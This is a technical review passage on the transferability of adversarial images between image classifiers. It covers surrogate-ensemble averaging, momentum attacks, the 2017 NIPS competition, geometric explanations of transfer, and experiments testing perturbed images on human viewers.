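$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_c e^{\bar z_c}}, \qquad \bar z_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{i,c}$$

With a single surrogate, all three formulas give the same loss. With several, the gradient of $J_{\text{prob}}$ is a weighted average of the gradients of the separate losses $L_i = -\log p_i$:

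$$\nabla J_{\text{prob}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla L_i$$

Each surrogate's weight is proportional to the probability it already gives the target. On a clean photograph, these probabilities are tiny but can differ by large factors. If one surrogate gives the target a probability of one in ten thousand and three others give it one in ten million, the first has 99.7 per cent of the weight, so the ensemble attack is at first almost entirely an attack on that one network. Liu and colleagues' separate Adam updates partly avoided this imbalance, but a plain sign step on the combined gradient does not correct it.

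### Coarse classes and the geometric mean

Elsayed and colleagues needed targets that anyone could recognise, and ImageNet's classes are too specific for that. They grouped some of them into six coarse classes: dog, cat, broccoli, cabbage, spider and snake. The probability of a coarse class is the sum of the probabilities of the fine classes in it. If $S$ is the set of fine classes that make up the target, then for surrogate $i$

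$$p_i = \sum_{c \in S} \frac{e^{z_{i,c}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{i,c'}}} = \frac{A_i}{A_i + B_i}, \qquad A_i = \sum_{c \in S} e^{z_{i,c}}, \quad B_i = \sum_{c \notin S} e^{z_{i,c}}$$

The coarse logit $F_i = \log(A_i/B_i)$ is the log odds of the target against everything else. Dividing the top and bottom of $p_i = A_i/(A_i+B_i)$ by $A_i$ gives $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-F_i})$. For the photograph with logits of 5 for "tabby cat", 3 for "lynx" and 0 for "toaster", a coarse class made of the tabby and the lynx has $A = 168.5$ and $B = 1$, so its coarse logit is 5.13 and its probability is 0.994.

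To combine ten surrogates, Elsayed and colleagues took the geometric mean of their probabilities, the $k$-th root of the product. They did this for both outcomes, the target and everything else, and then rescaled the two results to add up to 1:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i^{1/k}}{\prod_i p_i^{1/k} + \prod_i (1-p_i)^{1/k}}$$

This is the same as averaging the coarse logits. The denominator cancels when the probability of the target is divided by the probability of everything else:

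$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\Big)^{1/k}$$

Each ratio $p_i/(1-p_i)$ equals $A_i/B_i$, and its logarithm is $F_i$. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i$$

so $P$ is the probability that corresponds to the average coarse logit. The same argument works for the 1,000 fine classes, which means that Dong and colleagues' average of logits is also a rescaled geometric mean. Averaging the losses is closely related, since $J_{\text{loss}}$ is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean $\prod_i p_i^{1/k}$ without the rescaling.

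If the attacker groups the classes before averaging, different surrogates can reach the target through different classes within it. Suppose the target "dog" contains only "beagle" and "pug", and there is one other class. One surrogate gives the beagle a logit of 6, the pug 0 and the other class 3, while a second gives the beagle 0, the pug 6 and the other class 3. Each surrogate gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, and averaging their coarse logits, for "dog" and the other class, also gives 0.95. Averaging the fine logits first makes all three classes equal at 3, which lowers the combined probability of "dog" to 0.67.

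Some descriptions, including the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), add the logits instead of averaging them. With $k$ surrogates, the sum is $k$ times the average. If there are only two classes, this doesn't change a sign step, because each surrogate's contribution to the gradient grows by the same factor. With 1,000 classes, the larger logits concentrate the combined probability on the leading classes, so the gradient lowers those more and the rest less.

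### Three surrogates with very different outputs

Suppose there are two outcomes, the target and everything else, and three surrogates that give the target probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. The combined gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the three coarse logits,

$$\nabla_x J = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\nabla_x F_i$$

where the weight $w_i$ measures how strongly the attack pulls up surrogate $i$'s logit. Since the derivative of $p_i$ with respect to $F_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, the weights are

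$$w_i^{\text{prob}} = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad w_i^{\text{loss}} = \frac{1-p_i}{k}, \qquad w_i^{\text{geo}} = \frac{1-P}{k}$$

| Target probability from the surrogate | Pull, averaged probabilities | Pull, averaged losses | Pull, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.167 | 0.230 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.330 | 0.230 |
| Share of the total pull on the 0.01 surrogate | 3% | 62% | 33% |

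When the probabilities are averaged, the surrogate at 0.01 has almost no influence on the update, because the probability curve is nearly flat there. The surrogate at 0.5 is on the steepest part of the curve and has 71 per cent of the influence. A surrogate near 0 has more influence than one near 1 only if the second is closer to 1 than the first is to 0. For example, a surrogate at 0.000001 would have more influence than the others only once they had passed 0.999999.

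Averaging the losses does the opposite. Each surrogate's pull depends only on its own output and approaches its maximum of one third as the probability it gives the target class falls to zero. The attack therefore focuses on surrogates it has not yet fooled, but it can end up working mostly on one that is unusually hard to fool.

The geometric mean gives a combined probability of 0.31 and pulls equally on all three logits. The surrogate at 0.01 therefore gets a third of the pull however far behind it falls, and the other two thirds still go to surrogates that may already classify the image as the target. Equal pulls on the logits do not guarantee equal influence on the image, because some networks' logits are more sensitive to the pixels than others'.

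### Which average works best

The team that came third in the targeted track of the 2017 contest tried both averaging probabilities and averaging losses. They noted that, by Jensen's inequality, $J_{\text{loss}}$ is never smaller than $J_{\text{prob}}$, because the negative logarithm is convex. Lowering $J_{\text{loss}}$ therefore lowers an upper bound on $J_{\text{prob}}$. In the three-surrogate example, $J_{\text{loss}}$ is 1.80 and $J_{\text{prob}}$ is 0.76. The team also argued that $J_{\text{loss}}$ is easier to optimise, because it takes the logarithm of each network's output separately. In their targeted experiments, averaging losses did better for a given number of iterations.

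Dong and colleagues compared all three averages, but only for untargeted attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a limit of 16 and ten iterations, with three surrogates and a fourth network as the victim. These are the percentages of images that fooled the victim when the attack also used momentum:

| Victim | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
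| Inception-v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

With 1,000 images, each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so some individual differences are uncertain. However, averaging logits worked best against every victim model, both with and without momentum. Averaging probabilities beat averaging losses in all but one comparison.

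The two teams ranked probabilities and losses in opposite orders, and the pulls suggest a reason. Suppose that, under an untargeted attack, the same three surrogates assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 to the correct class. The attack has now failed to fool the last surrogate. Averaging probabilities still gives that surrogate 3 per cent of the pull, and averaging logits still gives it a third. Averaging losses gives it 0.7 per cent, down from 62 per cent in the targeted attack, because the loss of the correct class rises fastest on surrogates that already get the image wrong.

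The two teams found that averaging losses works better than averaging probabilities in targeted attacks and worse in untargeted ones. This would follow if attacks transfer better when they keep optimizing against the surrogates they have not yet fooled. Neither team tested this explanation, and the example has only two outcomes. Dong and colleagues themselves attribute the advantage of logits to the finer detail that logits retain about each model's output.

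### Momentum

Repeating the sign step makes an attack stronger on the surrogate but can make it weaker on other networks. Dong and colleagues made untargeted images with Inception-v3, using a limit of 16. One large step fooled Inception-v3 72.3 per cent of the time and Inception-v4 28.2 per cent of the time. Ten small steps fooled Inception-v3 every time but Inception-v4 only 22.8 per cent of the time. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely and does poorly on new data. In their analogy, the image is the model in training, the surrogates are its training data, and transfer is its performance on new data.

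Their remedy was momentum, a standard technique in optimisation. The attacker keeps a running sum of past gradients and takes the sign of that sum. For a targeted attack,

$$m_{n+1} = \mu\, m_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_n)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_n)\|_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_n - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{n+1})\big)$$

where $m_0 = 0$ and the decay factor $\mu$ determines how quickly old gradients fade. Dividing by the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries, puts every gradient on the same scale. Dong and colleagues added this because the size of the gradient varied between iterations, and one large gradient could otherwise dominate the sum.

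Suppose one pixel value has gradient entries of −3, 1, −3 and 1 in four successive iterations, in some small unit and after the division. Without momentum, the value moves up, down, up and down, and ends where it began. With $\mu = 1$, the method adds up all the gradients so far, which gives −3, −2, −5 and −4, so the value moves up all four times. When Dong and colleagues varied $\mu$ from 0 to 2, transfer was best at about 1.

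With momentum, the images made on Inception-v3 still fooled it every time, and their success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8 per cent. Successive updates also pointed in more similar directions. Dong and colleagues think this steadiness moves the image past small regions where the surrogate makes a mistake that other networks do not.

They also mention that momentum may help simply by producing a larger total change within the same maximum-norm limit, because pixel values that keep moving in one direction end up further from where they started. This could account for part of the improvement over plain repeated steps, but it can't account for the improvement over the single large step, which already moves almost every value by the full 16.

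The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 confirms that adding momentum to repeated steps fools other networks more often. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16, momentum raised untargeted success from 36.5 to 57.9 per cent on VGG-16 and from 7.5 to 14.5 per cent on a vision transformer. A single large step reached 54.6 and 11.9 per cent on the same two networks, so in this test momentum mostly recovered the transfer lost by repeating steps, while keeping near-perfect success on the surrogate. The benchmark's basic ensemble attack, which adds three more convolutional surrogates, reached 32.2 per cent on the vision transformer.

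In Dong and colleagues' ensemble tests, momentum raised the success rate on the victim model more than the choice of average did. With averaged logits, momentum added 16 to 26 percentage points, while averaging logits instead of losses added 4 to 9.

### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a contest for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defended classifiers. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence, so the attackers had to fool classifiers they could not inspect or query.

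The final round used 5,000 new photographs that the organisers had kept secret. For each batch of 100, they chose a maximum-norm limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random, and they clipped any image that exceeded it. An attack had 500 seconds per batch, which limited how many surrogates and iterations it could use. The round included 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks. Their untargeted images fooled the defences 78.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 34.6 per cent for the organisers' single-step baseline. The team averaged the logits of eight surrogates and used momentum to update each image over ten iterations. Four of the surrogates had undergone adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial images so that it can resist them.

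The result is weak evidence for this particular method, because the runner-up, Sangxia Huang, scored 77.7 per cent with a different one. Huang averaged the losses of seven surrogates and used no momentum, but distorted the image slightly at random before computing each gradient. Huang's attack succeeded at least 34.1 per cent of the time against every defence, whereas the winning attack's success rate fell as low as 13.6 per cent.

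*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested the winning method on three of the top defences and three of the organisers' baseline classifiers. Its average success rate was 66.4 per cent, which rose to 73.0 per cent when random resizing and padding were added.

In the targeted track, Dong and colleagues scored 40.2 per cent, twice the 20.0 per cent of the best baseline. They reported seeing no transfer in their own targeted experiments, so they aimed the attack at several widely used public models, including an adversarially trained network called Inception-ResNet-v2. The defence that came second in its track was the same network, with input images randomly resized and padded first. Much of the 40.2 per cent may therefore come from defences built on networks the attackers already had, rather than from transfer to unfamiliar ones. For every targeted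 attack in the contest, there was also at least one defence against which it never produced the target label.

Other entrants also had trouble with targeted attacks. The third-placed team found that targeted images made on one network almost never produced the target label on another. Huang left the random distortions used in the untargeted attack out of the targeted one because they severely reduced its success, even on the surrogate models.

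Dong and colleagues also measured targeted transfer outside the contest, using six surrogates, 20 iterations and a limit of 48, three times the usual maximum. With momentum, the surrogates gave more than 99 per cent of the images the target label. A seventh network with ordinary training did so for 11.4 to 17.6 per cent of the images, compared with 3.3 to 9.0 per cent without momentum. When the seventh network was adversarially trained, the rate stayed below 1 per cent.

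## 2014 to 2019: explanations from gradients and decision boundaries

Averaging surrogates and adding momentum improve transfer, but they do not explain why an image made on one network can fool another. Most explanations that researchers proposed between 2014 and 2019 are geometric. They concern the direction in which each model's loss rises and the model's decision boundary, which is the surface in image space where its answer changes from one class to another.

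### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\delta$ the perturbation, the score changes from $w \cdot x$ to $w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta$. The sign step moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in its helpful direction, so with $n$ pixels and an average weight of size $m$ the score changes by

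$$w \cdot \delta = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, while the total change grows with their number.

For a 784-pixel image of a digit on the 0 to 1 scale, if every weight has size 0.1 and each pixel can change by at most 0.25, the aligned perturbation changes the score by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. Random noise of the same size would typically change it by only 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7, because the signs would be random and most of the contributions would cancel.

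The same calculation may also explain why the perturbation transfers to other classifiers. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first classifier's on only 60 per cent of the pixels. The matching pixels outnumber the others by about 157, so the perturbation still changes the second classifier's score by 3.9. The two models need not be very similar, as long as the signs of their weights match more often than chance.

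Linear classifiers have this weakness. One linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent, and the sign step, at a limit of 0.25, raised it to 99 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build deep networks, which are not linear, from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and are therefore vulnerable to changes in the same directions.

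To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a deep network and tested two simpler models on them. One was a linear classifier. The other was a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to images close to a stored pattern and is therefore far from linear. When the deep network and the linear classifier both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. For the deep network and the radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3 per cent, still far above the 11 per cent expected from picking among the nine wrong digits at random. The researchers think the radial basis function network also has a strong linear component, and they concede that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

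### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the clean score $w \cdot x$ grows with the number of pixels just as the perturbation's effect does, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers got 2.7 per cent of clean digits wrong. To make them misclassify 99 per cent of the digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels made the classifier no easier to fool. However, enlarging a digit adds hardly any new detail, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when extra pixels add new patterns.

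They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial images. Each picture was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly, so an attacker could change its answer only by visibly turning the right half grey. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to produce the weakness, which also depends on the data and the weights the model learns from them.

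*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around an image. Many networks divide image space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The path from a clean image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, and more than a path in a random direction did, whereas the assumption, taken literally, would put both images in the same region. The result does not rule out a looser form of the assumption, because the loss can keep rising across many regions if their slopes are similar, and counting regions does not measure how much the slope changes.

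### Nearly unrelated gradients, similar boundaries

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* tested whether ImageNet networks share their weak directions, in which case their gradients should point roughly the same way. For each of the 100 photographs, Liu and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between the gradients of every pair of networks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The averages were between 0.01 and 0.04, and even the three ResNets reached only 0.03 or 0.04 with one another. Liu and colleagues concluded that the linear account, which its proposers had tested on small images, does not hold for ImageNet models.

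They then drew decision boundaries in the plane around the anemone fish photograph where they had counted labels. One axis of this plane was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction. For each of the five networks, they outlined the area in which the network still gave the correct answer, and the five outlines nearly coincided. All were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so a smaller change was enough to cause an error along that gradient, even for the other four networks, whose own gradients were almost at right angles to it. The first wrong label along VGG-16's gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Further from the photograph, the networks' labels diverged.

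These two findings are compatible because they concern different distances. A gradient gives the slope at one point, while the position of a boundary depends on how the loss changes over the whole path to it. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part that all the networks share and a private part that is seven times as long and unrelated between networks. The cosine between two such gradients is

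$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 7^2} = 0.02$$

which is in the range that Liu and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the private part changes quickly from one image to the next while the shared part stays the same. Averaging the gradient over 49 sufficiently different points nearby then shrinks the private part sevenfold, and the cosine rises to 0.5. Over a long path, the private slopes mostly cancel and the shared slope determines where the boundary lies.

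The numbers in this example are invented, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found that gradients averaged over a small neighbourhood of the image align better across models than raw gradients do, and that attacks using the averaged gradients transfer better.

A cosine of 0.02 also matters more than it seems to. The cosine between two random directions in 150,528 dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by only about 0.0026. In a linear approximation, a step with a root-mean-square change of 23.5 along one network's gradient affects a second network as much as a step of 0.02 × 23.5 = 0.47 along the second network's own gradient. Optimised attacks always fooled their own surrogate with changes of 1.2 to 1.6, so 0.47 is a substantial part of the change needed.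 However, the approximation is unreliable over such distances. In the anemone fish plane, a step in the direction that should have made the networks more confident of the correct class also led out of that class, and sooner than a random step did.

The plot also suggests why very small perturbations transfer badly. The area that VGG-16 classified correctly had a small hole near the photograph, where VGG-16 was wrong but the other networks were right. An attack that stops as soon as it fools VGG-16 could end in such a hole.

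### The target's region in the excluded network

For the targeted attack, Liu and colleagues drew a second plane around the same photograph. One axis ran from the clean image toward an adversarial image made with every network except ResNet-101, and the other was again a random direction at right angles. They outlined the area where each network predicted the target class. The areas for these four surrogates lined up well. ResNet-101 also had such an area, which was much smaller but centred in almost the same place.

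This suggests why an ensemble attack can produce a chosen label on an unfamiliar network, and why it often fails. An image near the edge of the surrogates' shared area would get the chosen label from all four but still fall outside the excluded network's smaller area. An image closer to the common centre would be more likely to work on all five networks.

All these boundary plots use the same photograph of an anemone fish, and each shows only two of 150,528 dimensions, so they do not show how often an excluded network has a matching target area. In the full experiment, ResNet-101 gave the target label to 43 of the 100 images made with an ensemble that excluded it. For the other 57, ResNet-101 either had no such area nearby or had one that the image missed.

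### Counting the directions that two models share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the size of the space of adversarial images that fool two models at once. The gradient gives the direction that raises the loss fastest, but any direction with a large enough component along it also raises the loss. They therefore looked for as many mutually perpendicular directions of this kind as possible.

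For a gradient $g$ and perturbations of Euclidean length $\epsilon$, suppose the loss must rise by at least $\gamma$ to cause an error. In a linear approximation, a direction is steep enough if its cosine with the gradient is at least

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}$$

The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of directions at right angles to one another add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of these directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this number, rounded down, is always achievable if the image has at least that many dimensions, and showed how to construct the directions. For example, if a cosine of 0.15 is enough, there are 44 directions, since 1/0.15² is about 44.4. The required rise $\gamma$ is unknown, so they tried several values, tested every resulting perturbation on the real model and kept the set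 with the most successes.

They tried this on MNIST with two fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and two convolutional networks. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 5, which is a root-mean-square change of about 46 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of directions that fooled the surrogate | 44.28 | 15.18 |
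| Average number that also fooled the victim | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random perturbations from the spanned space that fooled the surrogate | 99% | 80% |
| Random perturbations from the spanned space that fooled the victim | 89% | 63% |

The high success rate of random mixtures shows that the adversarial images form a continuous region rather than isolated points. Tramèr and colleagues argue that two such regions are more likely to overlap if each has many dimensions. The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions applies only to the fully connected pair. The convolutional networks, which are closer to those used on photographs, shared about two. The count also depends on the perturbation limit $\epsilon$. Doubling $\epsilon$ halves $\alpha$, which quadruples the number of directions in the linear approximation.

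*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) examines this trade-off for single models, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It relates an attack's success to the share of the image's dimensions along which the attacker may change it, so a restricted attacker's success can be estimated from an unrestricted attacker's.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the boundaries of different models are. From each test digit, they moved in a straight line toward an adversarial image, toward the nearest digit of another class, or in a random direction that eventually changed the answer, and noted where each model's answer changed. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the nearer one. In one test, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction and the victim's differed from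 it by 0.32 on average. Adversarial training of the victim increased the gap to 0.63, but a perturbation of length 5 was still more than enough to cross both boundaries.

### Data on which transfer fails

An image that fools one accurate model need not fool another, even if both models can be fooled. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by constructing a counterexample. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to separate 3s from 7s. The quadratic model can use products of pairs of pixels as well as single pixels. Both were more than 98 per cent accurate, and adversarial images transferred between them more than 60 per cent of the time.

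They then added a mark to two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so their product identified the digit perfectly, but neither pixel alone gave any information about it. The linear model could not use the mark and kept using the shape of the digit, while the quadratic model used the product. An attacker could fool the linear model with an ordinary gradient step and the quadratic model by reversing the sign of the product. Neither change worked on the other model, so fooling both required combining them.

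The mark is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues did not find a natural dataset that behaves the same way. Still, the example shows that adversarial images may not transfer between two vulnerable models, because transfer depends on whether the models rely on the same patterns.

In a related experiment, they made perturbations without using any model. They computed the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then shifted each digit away from its own average and toward the other. With a perturbation of length 4, accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for a linear model, from 99.3 to 43 per cent for a deep network and from 99.9 to 76 per cent for a convolutional network. In some images, a faint trace of the other digit was visible. The result showed that at least part of what the models had in common came directly from the data.

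### Three quantities linked to transfer

Similar boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer often is not. Wu and colleagues made untargeted images with a limit of 15 and five steps, using ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly. Images made on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, fooled VGG-13 in 58.7 per cent of cases, but images made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 in only 15.9 per cent. Swapping the surrogate and the target leaves both boundaries unchanged but changes the gradient that the attacker follows.

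Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separated what the surrogate contributes from what the victim contributes. Let $g_s$ be the surrogate's gradient and $g_v$ the victim's. An attacker who takes a step of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ along $g_s$ raises the victim's loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_v \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\|g_s\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g_v\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

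where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. The size of the victim's gradient, $\|g_v\|_2$, limits what any attack of this length can achieve, and the cosine gives the share of that maximum that the transfer attack obtains. With a length of 1, a victim gradient of size 5 and a cosine of 0.4, the loss rises by about 2, compared with 5 for an attacker who has the victim's weights.

Their third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss. They retrained the surrogate on different training sets of the same kind of data and computed the variance of its loss at a given image. If the loss varies a lot between training sets, a perturbation fitted to the details of one surrogate's loss is unlikely to work on another model.

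They tested these ideas on the digits 8 and 9, training surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks. They trained a complex and a simpler version of each type, usually getting the simpler one by penalising large weights more heavily.

- **Size of the victim's gradient.** Within each type, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. With full access and a perturbation of length 1, attacks caused errors on 96 per cent of images for the complex linear support vector machine and 19 per cent for the simpler one. Gradient sizes are not comparable across types, however. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool.
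- **Alignment.** The average cosine between two models' gradients had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity of the perturbations computed on them. It had a correlation of 0.91 with the victim's error rate under transfer, taken as a share of its error rate under a direct attack. In a second test, on software that detects malicious Android apps, the two correlations were 0.91 and 0.69.
- **Variability of the surrogate's loss.** Surrogates with less variable losses produced images that transferred better. At a perturbation length of 2, images made on the simpler linear support vector machine caused errors 69 per cent of the time, averaged over the victims, and images made on the complex one 22 per cent. For neural networks, the figures were 66 and 56 per cent.

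This can explain why adversarial images transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. The cosine is the same in both directions, but swapping the models changes which model's gradient size matters and which model's variability matters. Wu and colleagues independently found that simpler surrogates can do better. On MNIST, images made with a linear classifier (a network without hidden layers) fooled a network with eight hidden layers 64.4 per cent of the time, while images made with the deeper network fooled the linear classifier 31.2 per cent of the time.

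Models trained on similar data may be alike in many ways, so a correlation between gradient alignment and transfer does not prove that one causes the other. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) trained models with a penalty for having similar gradients. It reports that this penalty can make an image that fools one model fail on the other, which is better evidence that alignment is a cause of transfer.

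Demontis and colleagues found their correlations in two-class problems with small models, whose gradients were often closely aligned. The gradients of two of their simpler neural networks, trained on separate digits, had an average cosine of 0.80, compared with at most 0.04 for the ImageNet networks. A formula based on the gradient at the clean image probably predicts much less about large networks, whose gradients change quickly. An attacker also cannot measure the cosine without access to the victim's gradients.

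### Why separately trained models agree

The geometric accounts describe the conditions for transfer fairly well. An adversarial image also fools the victim if it goes far enough past the surrogate's boundary in a direction where the victim's boundary is also close. These accounts do not explain why two networks with different designs, trained from different random starting points, have boundaries close together in those directions.

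Two accurate models must agree on most ordinary photographs, but they need not agree on adversarial images. Tanay and Griffin showed that a linear classifier's boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data without making the classifier less accurate, provided it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. They attribute the strongest adversarial images to this kind of overfitting. But if each model merely overfitted its own training sample, the boundaries of models trained on different samples should tilt in different ways. Overfitting alone therefore does not easily explain why Szegedy and colleagues had already found some transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

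Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained on different samples of the same data learn similar weights because learning algorithms generalise. This leaves open what in the data makes different models vulnerable in the same directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposed that these directions are real patterns that help predict the class of ordinary images, so any accurate model is likely to learn them.

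## 2018 to 2023: testing the perturbed images on people

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, so a transfer attack on people has to use images made on networks. People share no weights or training images with those networks. If the perturbation still pushes their answers toward the target class, people and networks probably rely on some of the same visual patterns. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 with images optimised against ten networks at once, and knew of no thorough earlier test.

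### Ten networks and an imitation of the eye

All ten surrogates were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from six designs in the Inception and ResNet families. The attack averaged their coarse logits.

A network receives every part of an image equally sharply, but the human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze. A perturbation that depends on fine detail near the edge of the picture would therefore have no effect on someone looking at the middle. To allow for this, Elsayed and colleagues built a retinal layer, which blurs each part of the image according to its angle from the centre of gaze. For a point at distance $r$ from the centre of the picture, seen from a distance $d$, this angle is

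$$\theta = \arctan(r/d)$$

The subjects sat 61 cm from a picture 15.24 cm wide, so the middle of each edge was about 7 degrees from the centre and the corners were about 10. The layer uses measurements from macaques to estimate the finest detail the eye can resolve at each angle, and blurs away anything finer. Gradients can pass through the blur to the pixels, so the attack tends to make changes that a viewer could see.

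According to the paper's main text, every surrogate had this layer in front of it, but the appendix marks only five of the ten as trained with it. Those five were about 3.5 to 5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same designs.

### What the subjects saw

The 38 subjects each completed between 140 and 950 trials. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The subject looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, and then a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds, to cut short the subject's processing of the picture. The subject then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons.

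Elsayed and colleagues kept the exposure short because people given more time make so few mistakes that a small effect would be hard to measure. They also wanted to leave little time for the brain's feedback connections, which their networks lacked. But brief viewing may not make people as much like a simple network as the team assumed in 2018. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, a 2026 study using corrupted images, found that different people's errors do not agree more at shorter exposures.

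Each picture appeared in one of four conditions. Clean photographs gave the error rate due to the short exposure alone. In the adversarial condition, a perturbation with a maximum-norm limit of 32 pushed the photograph toward the other class in the pair. People could make more mistakes on these pictures simply because noise makes them harder to recognise, so a third condition turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept the amount and texture of the noise but broke its alignment with the picture. If noise alone caused the extra mistakes, people would do equally badly in the adversarial and flipped conditions.

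The fourth condition, called "false", used a photograph that belonged to neither class, such as an airplane, so both available answers were wrong. The photograph was perturbed toward one of the two classes with a limit of 40. If the perturbation had no effect on subjects or merely hid the airplane, they would have no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat" and would choose the target about half the time.

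Elsayed and colleagues also removed photographs that a subject could classify by colour or brightness alone. For example, they excluded cat and dog pictures with large green lawns, because nearly all of these showed dogs.

### Results for networks and people

Before testing people, Elsayed and colleagues tried the images on a ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained Inception-v3, two networks that weren't used to make them. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of adversarial images that each network assigned to the target class. The last two give the number of subjects who were less accurate on adversarial images than on the clean or flipped ones.

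| Pair of classes | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Subjects worse than on clean | Subjects worse than on flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 87 | 89 | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 85 | 87 | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 57 | 74 | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

With the perturbation flipped, neither network chose the target more than 1.5 per cent of the time. The flipped perturbations still lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 96–99 per cent to 85–93 per cent, mostly by causing errors other than the intended one.

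The effect on people was much smaller. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the 2018 data and found that people made more errors with adversarial perturbations than with flipped ones. The difference was conventionally moderate (Cohen's d of 0.66), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points. The interval may be too narrow, because the 91 combinations of subject and class pair came from only 38 people. In the original analysis, the difference was clear for the pets and the vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

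In the false condition, subjects chose the target significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for the vegetables. This result is the best evidence in the 2018 experiment that the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

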